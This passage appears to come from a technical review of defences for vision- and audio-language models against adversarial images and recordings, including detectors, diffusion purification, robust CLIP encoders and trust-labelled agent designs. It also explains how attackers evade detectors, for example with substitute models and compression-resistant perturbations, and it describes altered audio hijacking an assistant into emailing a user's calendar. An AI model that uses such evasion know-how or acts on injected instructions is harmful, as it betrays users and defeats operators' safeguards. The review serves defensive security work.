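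Now suppose the operator closes an account at its first alarm. Let $p$ be the chance that the detector catches an attempt and $a$ the chance that an uncaught attempt works. The attacker continues until one of these happens, so the chance of success before the first alarm is

$$P=\frac{(1-p)a}{p+(1-p)a}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $a=0.1$, this is $0.05/0.55\approx9\%$. Without the detector, a patient attacker would eventually succeed, so a detector that misses half of all attacks can still stop about nine in ten such attackers.

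Ordinary users would suffer under the same rule. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who uploads 100 harmless images has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm. If the operator waits for five alarms, that user's risk falls to about 0.3%, but the attacker's chance of success rises to

$$1-\left(1-\frac{0.05}{0.55}\right)^{5}\approx38\%.$$

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which makes the detector look better than it is. A user who uploads mostly screenshots may trigger false alarms repeatedly, and an attacker who finds one image that passes can reuse it.

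Closing accounts doesn't stop attackers who have their own copies of the model and the detector, because they can make thousands of attempts on their own computers and submit only the one that works. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors, however much computation each attempt seems to need. In a prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim, so closing it doesn't stop the attacker either. Alarms are still useful there, because a single one can lead the operator to a malicious image and allow the service to block every other copy.

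### Secret and varied detectors

Keeping a detector secret prevents an attacker from computing its exact gradient. Carlini and Wagner tested how much this helps by giving attackers the designs of detectors but not their weights. The attackers trained substitutes on similar data and made images to evade them, and those images evaded the real detectors too. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual rule in computer security and assume that the attacker knows the system's design. Secrecy may slow an attacker down, but an operator should choose a detector based on how it performs against an attacker who knows the detector.

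Using several detectors has a better foundation, provided that they make different mistakes. Take two bell-curve detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.95, and add their scores. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores within the harmless group, and within the malicious group, the distance between the group means becomes

$$d_{\text{both}}=d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

If the two detectors are uncorrelated, combining them raises $d$ from 2.326 to 3.290, the same as for a single detector with an AUROC of 0.99. At 1% false positives, the pair then catches 83% of attacks, compared with 50% for either alone. With a correlation of 0.8, the pair catches only 55% at the same false positive rate. Two detectors that read the same encoder are likely to be closer to the 0.8 case, while one that reads the encoder and one that reads the final answer may be closer to uncorrelated.

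An attacker who knows about both detectors can try to evade both at once, which adds a condition to the search. Choosing a detector at random for each input makes it harder to prepare for a particular one, as MirrorCheck's random choice of encoders is meant to do. But if an image evades one of four detectors and the operator picks among them at random, it gets through a quarter of the time, and an attacker who can resubmit it will soon succeed. Running all four on every image would catch it, but this takes more computation, and it causes more false alarms unless the operator raises each detector's threshold.

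## Altering inputs and limiting actions when detection fails

An operator can also guard against adversarial images and recordings that detectors miss. Software can alter every file before the encoder reads it, a developer can train the encoder to resist perturbations, and the service can restrict what the model does after processing a file from an untrusted source. These measures apply to every input, so they raise no false alarms, but their drawbacks also affect harmless inputs.

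### Compression and noise

JPEG compression discards fine detail to make a file smaller, and perturbations often consist of fine detail. Zhang and colleagues tested three alterations against their hidden instructions on MiniGPT-4: JPEG compression, random noise and DiffPure, which redraws an image with a diffusion model. They also tested a version of the attack that adds a visible patch. With clean images, 18% of answers were positive and 16% were negative. The table gives the share of positive answers for images meant to produce positive answers, then the share of negative answers for images meant to produce negative ones.

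| Alteration | Ordinary perturbation | Visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 33% | 54% / 33% |
| JPEG compression | 23% / 10% | 52% / 26% |
| Random noise | 66% / 32% | 55% / 32% |
| DiffPure | 23% / 11% | 25% / 18% |

Compression nearly cancelled the ordinary attack but hardly affected the positive patch. DiffPure brought both versions close to the clean rates.

Zhang and colleagues describe the results for noise as similar to those for compression, but noise raised the share of positive answers from 44% to 66%. They give no figure for clean images with added noise, so the noise may have strengthened the hidden instruction, or it may have made MiniGPT-4 more positive about any picture. An operator who tests an alteration should therefore also try it on clean images.

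Noise worked much better in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026). On LLaVA with its standard CLIP encoder, strong attacks cut caption quality and answer accuracy almost to zero. Adding noise to each image restored both to about the level of models trained to resist attack, even when the attacker allowed for the noise. It also raised the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean images' vectors from 0.53 to 0.71. These attacks only had to spoil the answer, and they changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. Zhang and colleagues' perturbations were up to four times as large, which may be why they survived the noise. Malik and colleagues caution that noise does not protect against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

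Compression is also much less effective against an attacker who expects it. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) altered product photographs so that computer-using agents would select the attacker's product. On Qwen3-VL, mild JPEG compression cut the success rate from about 93% to 22%, but perturbations designed to withstand compression succeeded 53% of the time. On three other models, designing for compression raised the success rate from 19–28% to 32–45%.

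### Redrawing an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To clean an uploaded image $x$, the software first adds some noise $\eta$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\eta,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in what a natural picture would probably contain. More noise erases more of the perturbation, and more of the picture with it.

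Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested this on a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to choose the right product from five on a web page, and the attacker altered the photograph of a wrong one. The changes, as large as 64/255, were visible to people, and some were designed to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply. The table gives the share of attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

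| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40% | 8% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 40% | 12% |
| Diffusion model | 3.0 points | 88% | 58% |
| Diffusion model with more noise | 5.3 points | 89% | 81% |

Redrawing worked far better than compression or noise and reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The figures in the last column come from 60 pages. Those for the diffusion models may overstate the protection, because attacks are hard to optimise through the redrawing process and a better attack might succeed more often.

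Some diffusion defences estimate how much noise each image needs. With one of these, SSNI, the agent was right on 57% of attacked pages, compared with 75% for a fixed noise level that reduced performance on clean pages equally. SSNI's estimate hardly rose for some of the altered photographs, so it added too little noise to them. A defence that adjusts to the attack has to detect it, so it can fail in the same way as a detector.

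### What happens to fine print, charts and quiet speech

Many diffusion defences shrink the image to 256 pixels a side, the size their diffusion model expects, which can erase small letters. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, shrinking and redrawing the images lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 35.7 points. When Lin and colleagues kept each image at full size and redrew it in overlapping tiles, accuracy fell by 4.0 points.

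That lower figure takes a lot of computing. It comes from redrawing each image 20 times and taking the most common answer, and at 1.41 seconds per copy the redrawing alone takes

$$20\times1.41\approx28\ \text{seconds}.$$

A single redrawn copy lost about 11 points on average, which is the better estimate for a service that redraws each image once. The software can't safely avoid this loss by leaving text unchanged, because attackers can put the perturbation in the text. In a test on the undefended model, perturbations confined to the strokes of letters succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for those confined to equally large areas without text.

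Redrawing an image can damage its text while leaving the scene largely intact. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how heavy compression affects vision-language models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, JPEG lowered the score on OCRBench, a reading test, by an average of 335 points out of 1,000, and accuracy on general questions about scenes by 13 points out of 100. StableCodec, which rebuilds images with a diffusion model, lowered the reading score by 662 points but scene accuracy by only 5. Redrawing may turn a 3 into an 8 in a street scene that is still recognizable. A defender would normally compress images less heavily, which would reduce accuracy less. Even so, *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that switching between JPEG settings that most people can't tell apart changed models' results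 on fine visual tasks.

Cleaning images can also lower accuracy outside reading tests. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) used a diffusion model to clean about 335,000 images that a question-answering system could look up. With no attack present, the system's accuracy fell from 82% to 70%. The cleaning took 23 hours on four graphics processors, or about one second of processor time per image.

None of these studies reports results for charts separately. Charts depend on thin lines, small axis labels and decimal points, so the reading results are probably the best guide. An operator whose users upload charts should compare the model's answers on the original and altered charts.

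For audio, the cost of added noise depends on how loud the speaker is. Engineers measure the gap between speech and noise in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{A_{\text{speech}}}{A_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $A$ is the typical amplitude. If the noise is a tenth as strong as the main speaker's voice, the gap is 20 decibels. For someone across the room whose voice reaches the microphone at a tenth of that strength, the gap is zero, and the noise is as strong as the voice. Compression can have a similar effect, because audio formats save space by dropping quiet sounds that louder ones mask. There appear to be no published measurements of what these defences cost on quiet speech. Audio research is thin in general: of the 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involved images or video and 9 involved audio.

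### Training an encoder to resist perturbations

Instead of altering the image, a developer can train an encoder whose vectors hardly move when someone alters it. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this by fine-tuning a copy of the CLIP encoder. If $E_0$ is the original encoder and $E_\theta$ the copy with adjustable weights $\theta$, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|E_\theta(x_i+\delta)-E_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

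For each training image $x_i$, the inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the copy's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean image. The outer step then adjusts the copy's weights to reduce that distance, and the two steps alternate. Suppose a clean image has the vector $(2,1)$ and the worst perturbation moves it to $(0,2)$, a squared distance of 5. After successful training, the worst perturbation might move it only to $(1.8,1.1)$, a squared distance of 0.05.

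The copy learns to reproduce the original encoder's vectors, so it can replace that encoder in LLaVA without retraining the projector or language model. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5 produce six chosen outputs, including a command to an email tool, by altering 25 images for each output. When each pixel value could change by at most 4/255 of its range, all 150 attempts worked with the original image encoder and none worked with the robust one. Images altered to attack LLaVA with the original encoder also failed once the robust encoder replaced it, so the replacement protects against attackers who know only the public encoder.

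The protection was weaker against jailbreak images with much larger changes than those used in training. At a perturbation size of 64/255, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 36 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 23 of 40 with the robust one. With unperturbed images, it gave harmful answers to 12 requests with the original encoder and 13 with the robust one. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate the robust encoder's resistance.

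Robust CLIP also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean images, from 37.1% to 27.6% on TextVQA, which tests reading, and from 74.5% to 68.3% on general questions. Later work has tried to reduce this loss. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes large losses on clean images to brief fine-tuning, and instead trains CLIP on perturbed images from the start. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) uses large encoders that have already learned to resist attacks. Under attacks that changed pixel values by up to 4/255, it answered 49% of general questions correctly, compared with 32% for Sim-CLIP, a fine-tuned encoder similar to Robust CLIP.

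Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, kept the brief fine-tuning but added captions. Their method, DAFT, also moves a perturbed image's vector towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong one. Malik and colleagues (2026) instead used an encoder trained at web scale on perturbed images and their captions, then trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with it. In a further version, they also used perturbed images when training these two parts.

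The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on clean and attacked images. The average covers four sets of questions, including TextVQA. Malik and colleagues allowed larger changes to the images, so accuracy on attacked images is comparable only within each paper.

| Test | Encoder | Average, clean / attacked | TextVQA, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, up to 4/255 | Original CLIP | 55.3% / 0.4% | 45.3% / 0.0% |
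| | Robust CLIP's method | 48.1% / 23.6% | 26.4% / 9.4% |
| | DAFT | 47.5% / 24.5% | 25.2% / 8.7% |
| Malik and colleagues, up to 8/255 | Original CLIP | 54.6% / 0% | 42.9% / 0% |
| | Robust CLIP's method | 48.5% / 14.2% | 31.0% / 5.7% |
| | Web-scale robust encoder | 51.9% / 25.9% | 39.0% / 16.4% |
| | The same, with perturbed images in the last stage | 49.4% / 30.2% | not given |

DAFT improves on the 2024 method by about one point but reads clean text slightly worse. Web-scale training made a bigger difference and recovered most of the lost reading ability. Even the best model's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 30.2% under attack. These attacks only had to cause a wrong answer, which is easier than making the model produce a chosen sentence.

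Training the rest of the model on perturbed images does not make up for an encoder that isn't robust. When Malik and colleagues tried this with the original CLIP encoder, average accuracy on clean images fell to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero.

Only operators who can change the model can use robust encoders. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers of real-world language models have adopted little of this research, and suggest that the loss of accuracy is one reason. The published tests of these encoders cover only images, not audio, and leave out images that change only the tone of an answer.

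### Treating the model's output as untrusted

If an attack gets through the encoder, the operator can still limit the damage. Software outside the model can record where each input came from, marking the user's typed request as trusted (1) and a file from a stranger as untrusted (0). Anything the model produces then takes the lowest mark among the inputs it used:

$$\ell(\text{output})=\min_j\,\ell(\text{input}_j).$$

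If a model processes an untrusted image, its output is also untrusted, even when the question is trusted. This includes its caption, its reasoning and any assessment of whether the image is safe. The untrusted label depends on the file's origin, so no perturbation can change it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes several systems that track data so that the component choosing an agent's actions never bases a decision on untrusted data. It contrasts their fixed guarantees with detectors and special training, which only make a successful injection less likely. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the underlying rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

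*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs and withdrawing them afterwards. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that sensitive tools should offer a preview, ask for confirmation and let the user undo an action. Tools that look harmless need limits too. For example, a web search can leak private data because the search terms go to someone else's server.

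Limiting a model's actions can prevent harm from attacks that a detector misses. Suppose an altered recording hijacks an assistant 60% of the time and a detector catches half of those hijacks. The attacker still succeeds 30% of the time, and more often after learning to evade the detector. But if the component that processes the recording has no email tool, the recording can't make it send an email, however often the hijack works.

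The restriction can also block what the user wants. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that one strict design, f-secure LLM, keeps untrusted data from influencing the agent's plan even when the user intends it to. A user who says "pay the amount on this invoice" wants the agent to act on a stranger's document. The service then has to refuse or show the user the payment for approval.

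None of these measures prevents a slanted answer. An attack has to use a tool to move money or send a file, and ordinary software can check the recipient or the amount before the tool runs. But an attack can make a falling share price sound like an opportunity without using a tool, because it only has to change the answer the user asked for. If the service withheld every answer based on an untrusted image, it could no longer answer questions about images. It can label these answers as based on an unverified source, but answers that aren't slanted would get the same label.

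### A voice assistant that can send email

Suppose a user gives an assistant a recording of a meeting with an outside company and types, "Summarise this and email the summary to Anna." Someone at the other company has altered the audio to make the assistant email the user's calendar to an outside address. Chen and colleagues carried out a very similar attack with AudioHijack.

The service might begin by compressing the recording or adding noise. This could break the perturbation, but the operator shouldn't count on it, since AudioHijack's echo-like changes seem to survive simple distortions. Making the model's choice of words more random doesn't solve the problem either. AudioHijack's success rate was still above 60% at nearly twice the usual randomness setting, although tool misuse fell faster than the attack's other effects because a tool command has to follow an exact format.

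The next layer divides the work between two models. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a planner receives only the user's trusted instructions. Here the planner takes the typed request and writes a plan to summarise the recording and send the result to Anna. A second model processes the recording and writes the summary, but has no access to email or the calendar. Ordinary software then puts the summary into the message without showing it to the planner, and takes Anna's address from the user's contacts. The altered audio can still hijack the second model, but it can only affect what the summary says.

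If the user speaks the request instead of typing it, the planner's input is no longer fully trusted, because the microphone may also pick up a nearby video or another person's voice. Before sending anything, the app should show the recipient, the attachments and the full message, and wait for a tap on the screen. A spoken "yes" isn't enough, since a recording could supply it. The app, not the model, should request this confirmation and should take the details directly from the outgoing email, because a hijacked model could skip the request or describe the email falsely.

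| What the altered audio tries to do | What stops it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Email the calendar to the attacker | The model that hears the recording has no email or calendar tool | Errors in the software that enforces the limit |
| Send the summary to someone else | The address comes from the user's request and contacts, and the app shows it before sending | A user who approves without looking |
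| Put a malicious link in the summary | Software removes links from text based on untrusted audio | A phone number or false instruction in plain words |
| Make the model claim it can't hear | Nothing reliable, though altering the audio may help | The user gets no summary |
| Make the summary favour the other company | Nothing reliable, though altering the audio may help | Anna receives a slanted account in the user's name |

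Confirmation does little to catch the last failure, the slanted summary, because the recipient is correct and the message reads normally. Anna has more reason to trust the summary than the recording because it comes from a colleague. If her assistant reads the email, it should also treat the summary as untrusted, but the mark identifying it as untrusted may not have been sent with the email. Someone would have to listen to the meeting to find the slant.
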